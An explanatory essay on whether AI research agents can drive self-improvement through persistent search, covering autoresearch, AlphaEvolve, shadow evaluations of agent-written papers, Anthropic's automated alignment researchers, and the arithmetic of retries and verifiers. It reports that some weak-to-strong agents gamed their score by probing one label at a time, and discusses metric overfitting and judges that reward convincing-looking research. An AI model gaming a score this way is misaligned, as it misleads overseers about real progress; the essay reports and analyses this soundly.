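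Karpathy called the charge "wrong and short-sighted". His agent learns from earlier experiments, uses tools and can rewrite the code in any way, whereas a tuning program can only adjust the settings it is given. He gave Kahn's other critics a similar answer about neural architecture search, an older way of automating model design, which he called "totally useless by comparison". But he also admitted that without more specific instructions the agent seems to default to something like hyperparameter tuning, and that he had briefly considered the name "autotune".

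His best counterexample came from a second round, which cut the training time again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. This time the agent added new components to the model, including a "smear gate" and a "backout skip connection", and some of them helped. A program that only tuned the existing settings could not have found them, because they required new code. However, Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project where people compete to train a small model quickly. The agent did useful work adapting the ideas to a different codebase, but people had already done much of the inventing.

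Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested the argument directly in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave nine search methods the autoresearch task, with 24 hours of GPU time each and three separate runs per method. A script extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's code, and the researchers chose a sensible range for each. Most methods could vary only those settings, but one agent could rewrite the code, as in the original autoresearch. The researchers ran that agent with several language models, including Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, and Claude Opus 4.6.

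| Method | What it could change | Average best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting recipe | nothing | 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | the 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | the 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | all the training code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES, a classical method | the 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | all the training code | 0.9770 |
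| TPE, a classical method | the 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6, a hybrid | the 14 settings | 0.9739 |

TPE divides its past trials into good and bad ones, then proposes settings that are common among the good and rare among the bad. Claude effectively tied with it, since the gap was 0.0002 and repeated runs of either method varied by about ten times that much. Ferreira and colleagues' conclusion that even frontier models fall short of TPE is therefore slightly too strong. With only Qwen, the agent was clearly worse, and when it could adjust only the 14 settings, it did worse than random search.

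The critics were right about tuning, at least with the models of early 2026. But this is a strange result to use against persistent search, because TPE matched a frontier model without any knowledge of Transformers. It worked only from a list of numbers and a score, while the frontier model had presumably been trained on most of the published research on Transformers. People helped TPE by choosing sensible ranges, but the search itself involved no understanding of why a setting worked.

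Random search over the same settings and ranges improved on the starting recipe only about a quarter as much as TPE did. More than half of its trials ran out of memory and crashed, compared with 11% for TPE. Some of the language-model methods crashed about as often as random search, even though they could see every earlier failure. Blind trial and error worked poorly here, and most of TPE's improvement came from learning from failures.

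Results from Centaur, the hybrid, suggest that knowledge still helps. The classical method CMA-ES proposes most of the trials, and a language model may overrule it on about 30% of them. In one case, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and the model changed it to 64, which suits the hardware better. But when Ferreira and colleagues let Qwen make 80% of the choices, the hybrid did worse than CMA-ES alone.

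*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reports a better result for agents on a task with more varied choices. Two agents, using Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days to detect collisions in dashcam videos. They could combine different video models, loss functions and training settings, with 108,000 possible combinations, not counting continuous settings. In the paper's comparison of search methods, the agents scored 0.985 after 50 experiments, while random search scored 0.965, where 1 is perfect. That is a large difference, but Li was testing his own software, and elsewhere the paper gives the best score of the whole project as only 0.9245. It is plausible that the agents did better than random search, since knowing that a video model suits video should help, but the size of the difference deserves little weight.

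### Human progress also comes from small changes

People, too, rely on small, unoriginal changes to improve AI. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, examined the competition behind modded-nanogpt. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time for a small language model from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

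METR's researcher graded each record by how deep its idea was. A shallow record might lower one setting or install a newer software library, while a moderate one takes some expertise but little originality. Together, shallow and moderate records produced about a 21-fold speedup, out of 31-fold overall. Because speedups multiply, the deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only about another 1.5-fold. One record gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library.

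The grades are one person's judgment, made with help from Claude, and they exclude the work of writing the library, which required a very good understanding of attention. Still, most of the gain in this competition came from steps that a persistent agent could plausibly take.

AI agents have begun to help set records. Four are credited jointly to an AI system and a person, and METR rates all four as shallow or moderate. One system, Station, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Tenacity helps most with this kind of problem. But the record list leaves out failed attempts, so nobody can calculate these agents' success rate or tell how much their human partners steered them.

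Agents have already outperformed human researchers on some problems, including an open one in AI safety. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results. It helped that the problem was well specified and had a score to aim at.

### AlphaEvolve

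AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has already used this sort of search to speed up the training of the models that run it. Novikov and colleagues described it in a 2025 paper, *AlphaEvolve*. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts the system may change, and writes code that scores any version automatically. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, together with their scores.
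2. Google's Gemini language models propose changes. A small, fast model supplies many ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The scoring code runs each new program and measures how well it does.
4. Promising programs go into the database, where they can serve as material for later prompts.

The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the current best, for much the same reason that the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive. The search is guided because the language model usually suggests sensible code. Only a few of its suggestions need to work, since the scoring code discards the failures.

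One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training. The chip has to break each multiplication into smaller blocks, and the best block sizes depend on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the sizes that made these multiplications 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also sped up a widely used attention routine by up to 32.5% and found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

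A Gemini model therefore helped to cut the training time of later Gemini models by 1%. On a loose definition that is recursive self-improvement, but it would take 69 such rounds to halve the training time. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each round of the loop takes months. To keep the loop going, the saved time would also have to go into something like a larger model or more experiments.

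### Keeping the metric honest

AlphaEvolve's task had an unusually good verifier. The block sizes don't affect the result of a multiplication, so only running time had to be measured, and running time is hard to game. Most metrics are easier to game, and a search that tries thousands of changes will exploit their weaknesses even if nobody intends it to.

Suppose a student takes a test with 100 true-or-false questions. She can't read the questions, and she learns only her total score. She answers at random and gets about 50. Then she changes her first answer. If her total goes up, she keeps the change, and if it goes down, she changes it back. After doing the same with every other answer, she has a perfect score, but she still doesn't know what the test was about and would get about 50 on a new one.

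The student has overfit to the test, using the same keep-or-revert rule as autoresearch. A language model's validation text is much larger than 100 questions, so the effect is slower and weaker, but each decision to keep a change still leaks a little information about that text. adlrocha says that Karpathy acknowledged the risk. A commenter on Hacker News asked whether the improvements were "just industrialized overfitting", and another replied that this is basically what machine learning researchers do.

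An agent that keeps searching can also mistake luck for improvement. Seven runs of the same code on nanochat's leaderboard scored between 0.2512 and 0.2677. A model needed 0.2565 to match GPT-2, so four runs passed and three failed. If an agent tried 700 changes that had no effect and judged each by a single run with that much variation, the luckiest run would score about 0.273, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. That is higher than the 0.2690 that autoresearch's real improvements averaged.

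Repeating the winning run a few times would expose this kind of luck. (Autoresearch also guides its search with a different score, bits per byte, which varies less.) But catching the student takes a new test, because her answers get 100 every time she repeats the old one. Karpathy's 20 changes passed something close to a new test, since the agent tuned a 12-layer model for bits per byte, while the record used a 24-layer model and a different set of tests. Overfitting may explain some of the gains that disappeared between sessions, but it can't easily explain the 11%.

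A metric can also be wrong from the start, and then persistence doesn't help much. In Li's study, the evaluation code loaded the wrong split between training and test videos, so 8,730 of the 10,469 experiments were scored on a contaminated test set. Another bug made the software ignore the agents' choice of loss function, so their adjustments to it had no effect. Li writes that resolving such errors took human debugging.

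Even an accurate score can reward the wrong thing. Scoring a model after five minutes of training favors changes that help early, including some that would hold the model back over a month. A Hacker News commenter recalled an older experiment in which a search algorithm designed a circuit on a reprogrammable chip, with no requirement that the circuit work on other chips. The circuit met its goal, but it relied on electrical quirks of that one chip, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on another chip of the same model.

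Sensible precautions include keeping some tests hidden from the agent, replacing them regularly and checking the winners on larger models. All of these take extra compute or effort, while the method is attractive mainly because its experiments need little of either. A hidden test also becomes less reliable each time someone uses its result to decide what to keep, because those decisions favor changes that do well on that particular test.

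Karpathy thinks persistent agents can improve any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a stand-in that takes less compute, such as training a smaller model. For recursive self-improvement, the metric would have to track how good the next model is at AI research, which no five-minute run can measure. He is less optimistic about goals that are hard to score. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he says in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. Salvaggio's example, judging whether a research question is worth asking, is especially hard to score.

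## The view that search without understanding stalls

Before there is anything to score, a researcher has to choose a question, find concepts that fit it, and notice when an approach isn't working. Autoresearch left nearly all of this to Karpathy. He had decided that bits per byte was worth lowering, and the loop could not have switched to a better goal, whatever its results.

People who expect search to stall think these decisions set the long-run pace of AI. They expect a search to find the improvements that current ideas allow, and then to need a new idea. The gains from autoresearch and AlphaEvolve don't count against this view, because a search can do well before it stalls. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can't "hill-climb" (improve step by step against a score) their way to deciding what evidence would settle a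 question or recognizing that they should start over.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The most precise basis for this view comes from the computer scientist François Chollet. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that high skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes

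*skill reached × difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)*

and the definition averages this over a stated range of tasks. The difficulty of generalizing is higher when the task is less like anything the system has met before.

Suppose two systems learn to cut the training time of the same model by 11%. One needs 700 experiments, as Karpathy's agent did, and the other needs 70. If they started with the same knowledge, the second is more intelligent on this definition, even if both produce the same training program.

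Chollet thinks we mistake skill for intelligence because we are used to judging people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have a general ability to learn. A chess program may have no such ability, since the intelligence was in the researchers who wrote it. He calls this mistake confusing a process with its product. A faster training recipe is likewise a product, and self-improvement can continue only if the process that produced it can also handle the next problem, which may be very different.

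But he also grants that performance on a task is the right measure if people only want that task done as originally specified. Google wanted faster matrix multiplication and got it, so the number of bad candidates AlphaEvolve threw away hardly mattered. Efficiency matters more when experience is scarce. No company can afford 700 full-scale training runs, although an agent can run a five-minute experiment that many times.

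Some readers accept Chollet's measure of intelligence but not as a definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical worry that a high score on ARC, the set of abstract puzzles Chollet built to test his idea, might show an aptitude for that kind of puzzle and little else.

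### Chollet's argument against an explosion

Chollet attacked the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. In an interview transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says his first objection was that the idea relies on an unstated definition of intelligence. If intelligence is always efficiency over some range of tasks, as he defines it, a system that gets better at rewriting its own code has become more intelligent about code, but someone still has to show that the gain extends to everything else.

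Critics replied quickly, with MIRI publishing *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* in December 2017. In the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a commenter responds to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats guessing on average across every possible problem. The commenter argues that a machine only has to outperform people in this universe, where problems have plenty of structure. That seems right, so Chollet needs a better argument than the theorem.

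The idea of bottlenecks supports this view. Speeding up one part of a system leaves the slower parts to limit the overall pace. Suppose a laboratory spends 80% of its research time on coding and experiments, and 20% on deciding what to try. If a new model doubles the speed of the first part, research as a whole becomes 1.67 times as fast. Further doublings bring that to 2.5, 3.3 and 4 times, but speeding up this part alone can never bring it past 5. The process is recursive because each model helps build the next, but the speedup still levels off.

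The 80% figure is invented, and the ceiling depends heavily on it. At 98%, research could go fifty times as fast. If models became faster at deciding what to try, there would be no fixed ceiling, so a lot depends on whether they can do that at all.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

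Ordinary peer review would be a noisier test. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the accepted ones.

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- **Personas.** Can a language model's personality be divided into traits that correspond to directions in its weights, so that developers can measure and adjust each one? Two of this paper's authors, from the UK AI Security Institute, helped to set up the test.
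- **TabPFN.** Models such as TabPFN make predictions from tables of data, and their accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The task was to design an alarm that works without knowing the right answers, ignores harmless changes, and makes use of how these models work inside. This question came from a group that includes Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto.

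Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 of API credit for the model, further credit for GPUs, and a computer with full internet access. The team gave it five days and later added a sixth. The agent could hand work to subagents. It could also have its drafts reviewed by a subagent that was given only the finished paper, and by three outside AI reviewing tools.

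The authors rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the Personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. Nguyen wrote that the TabPFN agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that none existed. David Africa, one of the Personas authors, called the Personas agent's choices "bizarre". It had picked five traits by hand, trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, and measured each trait largely by counting such words.

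The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired a group of rented GPU machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. The team had to fix one bug in OpenClaw, but the agents solved the other technical problems themselves. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make the papers look better. The Personas agent also had one result that interested Africa, which was that a model can pick up the style of a misbehaving model without starting to misbehave.

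### What went wrong

Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach after that. The Personas agent had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. The first gave some positive results, so the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within fourteen hours, leaving about 110 hours before the original deadline. It had failed to build the alarm, and it spent the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist.

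Criticism made little difference. Over fifteen rounds of self-review, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to favorable feedback on some early drafts from the most lenient outside tool. Both final papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

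The agents also left most of their credit unspent. The Personas agent used just over a third and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time. One of them declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

To check whether OpenClaw or Claude was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. They added a loop that restarted the agent with a fresh review whenever it stopped with time and money left. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It switched between hypotheses for most of that time and began to scale one up only after using most of its credit, which left a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It tested its ideas on a dataset with a real shift in the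 data, whereas Claude had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But its experiments were also too small, and it made no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues report no author grades for this run, so the comparison rests on their own reading of it.

They also tried self-improvement on a small scale, giving Claude Fable 5 the logs from early pilot runs and asking it to improve the scaffold. Fable relied heavily on a single run and swapped rules around without fixing the main problems. This is discouraging for the idea of a self-improvement loop, but Anthropic deliberately limits what Fable 5 can do in AI research, and a model without those limits might have done better.

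### Too little tenacity or too little judgment?

Karpathy praised agents for never getting tired, yet two agents stopped with most of their money unspent. The simplest explanation is that they lacked tenacity. That would be good news for believers in persistent search, because tenacity is easy to add with a few lines of code that restart an agent every time it stops.

The GPT-5.6 run had those lines of code and failed too. The TabPFN agent had also kept going through ten rounds of review and revision on the same paper. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that several more weeks would not have changed the direction of the work, and the logs seem to support this.

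The agents gave up on promising directions after one or two weak tests, then stuck with a poor direction through more than a dozen rejections. More tenacity would help with the first mistake but make the second worse. Both come from misjudging evidence. The agents gave too much weight to a small experiment on artificial data and too little to a long series of bad reviews.

A lack of conceptual understanding doesn't fully explain this either. The human authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The reviewing subagent also found most of the flaws the human graders found. For example, it pointed out that six failed signals do not show that every possible signal would fail, which was essentially Nguyen's objection. But it listed the serious flaws among many trivial ones, and the agents treated them as roughly equal in importance.

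So the missing ability looks most like research judgment, though the team's members disagree about what to call it. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into their first conclusions.

One experiment, run by the research group Epoch AI and cited by Kirgis and colleagues, does point to a deeper problem with learning. Leading models played a complicated board game 30 times and did not improve, even though they could write down lessons as they went. This is a very poor result on Chollet's definition, because the models gained experience without becoming more skilled.

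The shadow evaluations have several limitations. They cover only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The task required a paper, so an agent with nothing to report had some reason to present a failure as a finding. The bug in OpenClaw also wiped an agent's working context 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. Kirgis and colleagues think this mattered little because both agents failed in similar ways, but losing context could easily make an agent forget its instructions.

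The core team is also known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They disclose this, and they have released the reviews and many of the logs. Since the papers scored 1 and 2, moderate grading bias probably would not have changed the verdict. Newer models might change it, and the team plans to repeat the test with some of them.

### Agents with a score to aim at

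The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, where Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem: training a strong model well with labels only from a weaker one. This stands in for the problem people will face if they ever have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 65% recovers a quarter of the gap, so it scores 0.25.

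Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000. The comparison slightly favors the agents, because two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in only 112 hours, and the researchers were adjusting existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. Even so, 0.97 is close to the maximum, and several of the agents' successes came in directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

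Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, suggests that agents might make up for a lack of research taste by trying a large volume of ideas, using many experiments to "brute force" findings that would otherwise take a researcher with excellent judgment. Wen and colleagues wonder whether research needs taste at all, or just a wide enough variety of ideas.

But the researchers supplied some of that variety by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each piece of training data gets. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still got almost three times the human score. More detailed guidance made the results worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did badly because they could no longer try a small test before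 committing to a large one.

The agents in this project tested an idea with few resources before committing to it, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did very poorly. They may have done better partly because a bad choice affected their score almost immediately.

The methods did less well elsewhere. The best one, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's real training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their trial was too simple. If the result holds, it is the kind of stall the skeptics predict, because a gain that appears only in small test models does not improve the next generation.

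The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not foreseen. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, as the student did with her true-or-false test. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified such entries.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger project in which agents trained small models to avoid ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). (The first author is Chen Yueh-Han, not the Chen who surveyed 1,250 papers.) Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, testing each method they proposed with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

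The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The score is the geometric mean of the results, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so an agent can't do well by ignoring one benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap to perfect behavior on two benchmarks and does nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero.

This worked for all ten failures. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

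Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human proposals closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people, and Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best of the six.

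In a further experiment, the team started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. If AI lacked the judgment to choose a research direction, the human ideas should have helped.

The published literature probably explains part of this. Every run began with a survey of it, and 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Earlier researchers had in effect already chosen the direction. The agents in the shadow evaluations also read the literature, but it didn't contain a method that would answer their question.

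### Who set the problem

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question | The authors of the two unpublished papers | The researchers | The researchers, from widely studied failures |
| Measure of success | Would the authors accept the paper? | Share of the performance gap recovered | Share of the safety gap closed |
| Who chose the measure | The research team, using a conference review form | The researchers | The researchers, using mostly public benchmarks |
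| Feedback during the run | Written reviews by AI | A score for every submission | A score for every approved method |
| Outcome | Two rejections | 0.97, against 0.23 for two people | Improvement on all ten failures |

People chose the question and the measure in all three cases. The Anthropic agents also received a score after every attempt. A score removes much of the need for judgment, because an agent can see that a direction is failing without weighing the evidence. Designing that score also took judgment. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimize a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

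None of the three studies gave agents the same question with and without a score, so other differences could explain part of the contrast. Anthropic's agents, for example, worked in teams and tried many more methods. Anthropic also tested its own models on problems it had picked, and it admits it chose the weak-to-strong problem because it suits automation unusually well. It has published the code for both projects.

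Kirgis and colleagues accept that their result may not determine how fast AI research can go. A laboratory might not need agents that can handle open-ended questions if most of its progress comes from improving known scores, as most of the speedup in the modded-nanogpt competition did. People could then keep choosing the questions, and research would speed up until it was limited by how fast they could choose. "Stall" would be too strong a word for that, at least for the first several years.

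### Can judgment become a score?

Agents might still acquire research judgment the way they acquired programming skill, by training against a verifier. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the AI reviews might serve as one. If a model can recognize bad research more reliably than it can avoid producing it, reinforcement learning could use its reviews as a reward. But they can't say how accurate the reviews were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have got the same result.

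Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong methods might help a model learn from imperfect teachers to judge things that are hard to score, such as how well someone has planned a research project. Chen and colleagues propose training models to predict whether an experiment will work before anyone runs it, which would help most with experiments that take days.

A learned judge can also be wrong in ways that nobody notices. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can happen in safety research even if the agents are honest, because some of the work is too vague to check reliably and people and agents may overlook the same mistakes. An agent trained to satisfy such a judge would learn to produce research that looks convincing. New problems are harder still, because there is no score to aim at until somebody notices something is wrong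 and works out how to measure it.

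## How to tell brute force, guided search and understanding apart

A good training recipe looks the same whether an improver found it on the first try or the thousandth, so to tell brute force from understanding, we have to look at how the improver found it, starting with how many tries it needed.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, so a failure doesn't change the odds of the next one. A single try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

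*1 − (1 − p)^k*

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

An improver whose ideas work one time in a thousand has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. If its ideas worked one time in a hundred, it would need only 100 tries for the same chance. When successes are rare, the chance of finding at least one depends almost entirely on the success rate per try, *p*, multiplied by the number of tries, *k*. Making each proposal ten times as likely to work therefore raises that chance about as much as making ten times as many proposals. At autoresearch's rate of about one success in 35, 100 tries would have a 94% chance of finding at least one improvement.

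Tenacity can therefore replace insight, and which is cheaper depends on the price of each attempt and how often it succeeds. *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a METR note by Tom Cunningham (2026), describes a measure that divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. A system that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in 100 costs $100 per success on average. A cruder system that costs five cents per attempt and succeeds one time in 1,000 costs only $50 per success.

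The formula assumes independence, which often fails in practice. Two models could each get 1% of their answers right on a set of 100 problems, one because it has a 1% chance on every problem, and the other because it always solves the same problem and never solves the others. After 100 tries at each problem, the first model would have solved about 63 and the second only one. Retrying helps only on problems the model has some chance of solving. Much of the argument about whether search stalls is about which of these two models real ones resemble more.

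### Why the verifier often matters more than persistence

If the bicycle lock had ten wheels instead of four, and the only test were whether the shackle opens, a thief might have to try all ten billion codes, which would take 317 years at one a second. If each wheel clicked at the right digit, he would need at most ten tries per wheel, or 100 in total, and would finish in under two minutes.

The same arithmetic applies to any project that depends on ten choices in a row:

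| Options worth trying at each step | Check only at the end | Add one check halfway | Check every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 200,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 64 | 20 |

A thief who works twice as fast still needs up to 158 years. One extra check halfway through the code cuts the work by a factor of 50,000. If he instead knows enough to narrow each wheel to two plausible digits, he has only 1,024 codes to try, even without any clicks. Checks and knowledge reduce the number of tries he needs exponentially, while persistence only multiplies the number he can make.

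Real verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and the test wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, about one good one and ten bad ones will pass, so only about one in eleven of those that pass is good. Trying 10,000 candidates produces about ten good passes and a hundred bad ones, which is the same ratio. If better proposals make one candidate in 100 good, about half of those that pass will be good. More attempts and better proposals are therefore interchangeable only when the verifier is reliable.

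Software tests are among the better verifiers available, but they have this problem too. METR's *Notes* summarize a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified.

Some older results show how much the benefit of repeated attempts depends on being able to check the answers. As METR recounts, AlphaCode, an early programming system, solved close to 0% of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as the number of attempts rose ten-thousandfold. But without an automatic verifier to pick out the correct answer, the usual substitutes, such as majority voting, stopped improving much after several hundred attempts, even though the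 attempts often included a correct answer.

### Score against spending

This makes a single score hard to interpret. Suppose one system solves 60% of a set of problems when it spends $10 on each, and 63% when it spends $100. Another system guesses at $1 a try, and each guess has a 1% chance of solving any given problem, so it solves about 10% of the problems at $10 each and 63% at $100. The two systems score the same at $100 per problem, but at $10 the first solves about six times as many. At $1,000 the guesser would solve nearly all of them.

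*Metrics of Agent Ability* begins by plotting an agent's score against the resources it uses, and does the same for a person. If the agent's curve is nearly flat, a single score is enough. If the curve keeps rising, any score depends on the chosen resource budget, so the results should also include how fast the score rises.

A person's curve can be plotted on the same graph as the agent's. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, a pattern Cunningham calls "tortoise-hare". The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same money. It has no finite value if the agent does better at every budget, and it can be unstable when the two curves have similar slopes.

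A rising curve suggests that much of the system's success comes from search, but a high, flat one doesn't prove understanding, because a system that had memorized the answers would have one too. The curves also depend on details such as whether the agent knows its budget in advance, since it might plan a day's work differently from a week's. The spending should include the cost of experiments, because a model can use a few cents of computation to propose a training run that costs a million dollars.

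Comparing the curves of successive models is more informative. METR quotes a 2026 paper by Jessica McFadyen and colleagues, which found that newer models improve mainly by completing more tasks, and more reliably, and less by completing the same tasks at lower cost. If newer models only searched faster, most of the improvement should have been in cost.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

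This arithmetic is useful for judging reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the version developers use most for reasoning, a program checks the model's answers and assigns the reward. RLVR clearly raises scores, but people dispute whether the model gains new abilities or only becomes more likely to produce answers it could already reach. If it only becomes more reliable, a model that trains on its own successes will eventually reach a limit set by the model it started from.

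Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is right. With one attempt, the trained models solved more problems. With tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, one original model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

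An invented example with two problems, A and B, shows how this can happen:

| | Chance per try on A | Chance per try on B | Average score, 1 try | Average score, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model eight times as good on a single try. But it no longer succeeds on B, even occasionally, and with enough tries those rare successes were almost as useful as frequent ones.

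Yue and colleagues also found that the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved on a hard mathematics contest. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which means learning from the written reasoning of a stronger model, stayed ahead of the original however many attempts both had. This is a problem for self-improvement, because a company with the best model has no stronger model to distill from.

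### The replies to Yue

A weakness of pass@k is that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a contest for strong high-school students.

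Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved in one benchmark, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. But they checked few problems and did not measure how often the sound solutions appeared. Wen, Liu and colleagues' evidence is weakened by their reliance on a small language model to grade the reasoning, with only some checks by hand. They also found no improvement on Minerva. Their result shows that some of the original model's late gains on AIME were lucky guesses, but it doesn't show that training created new kinds of reasoning.

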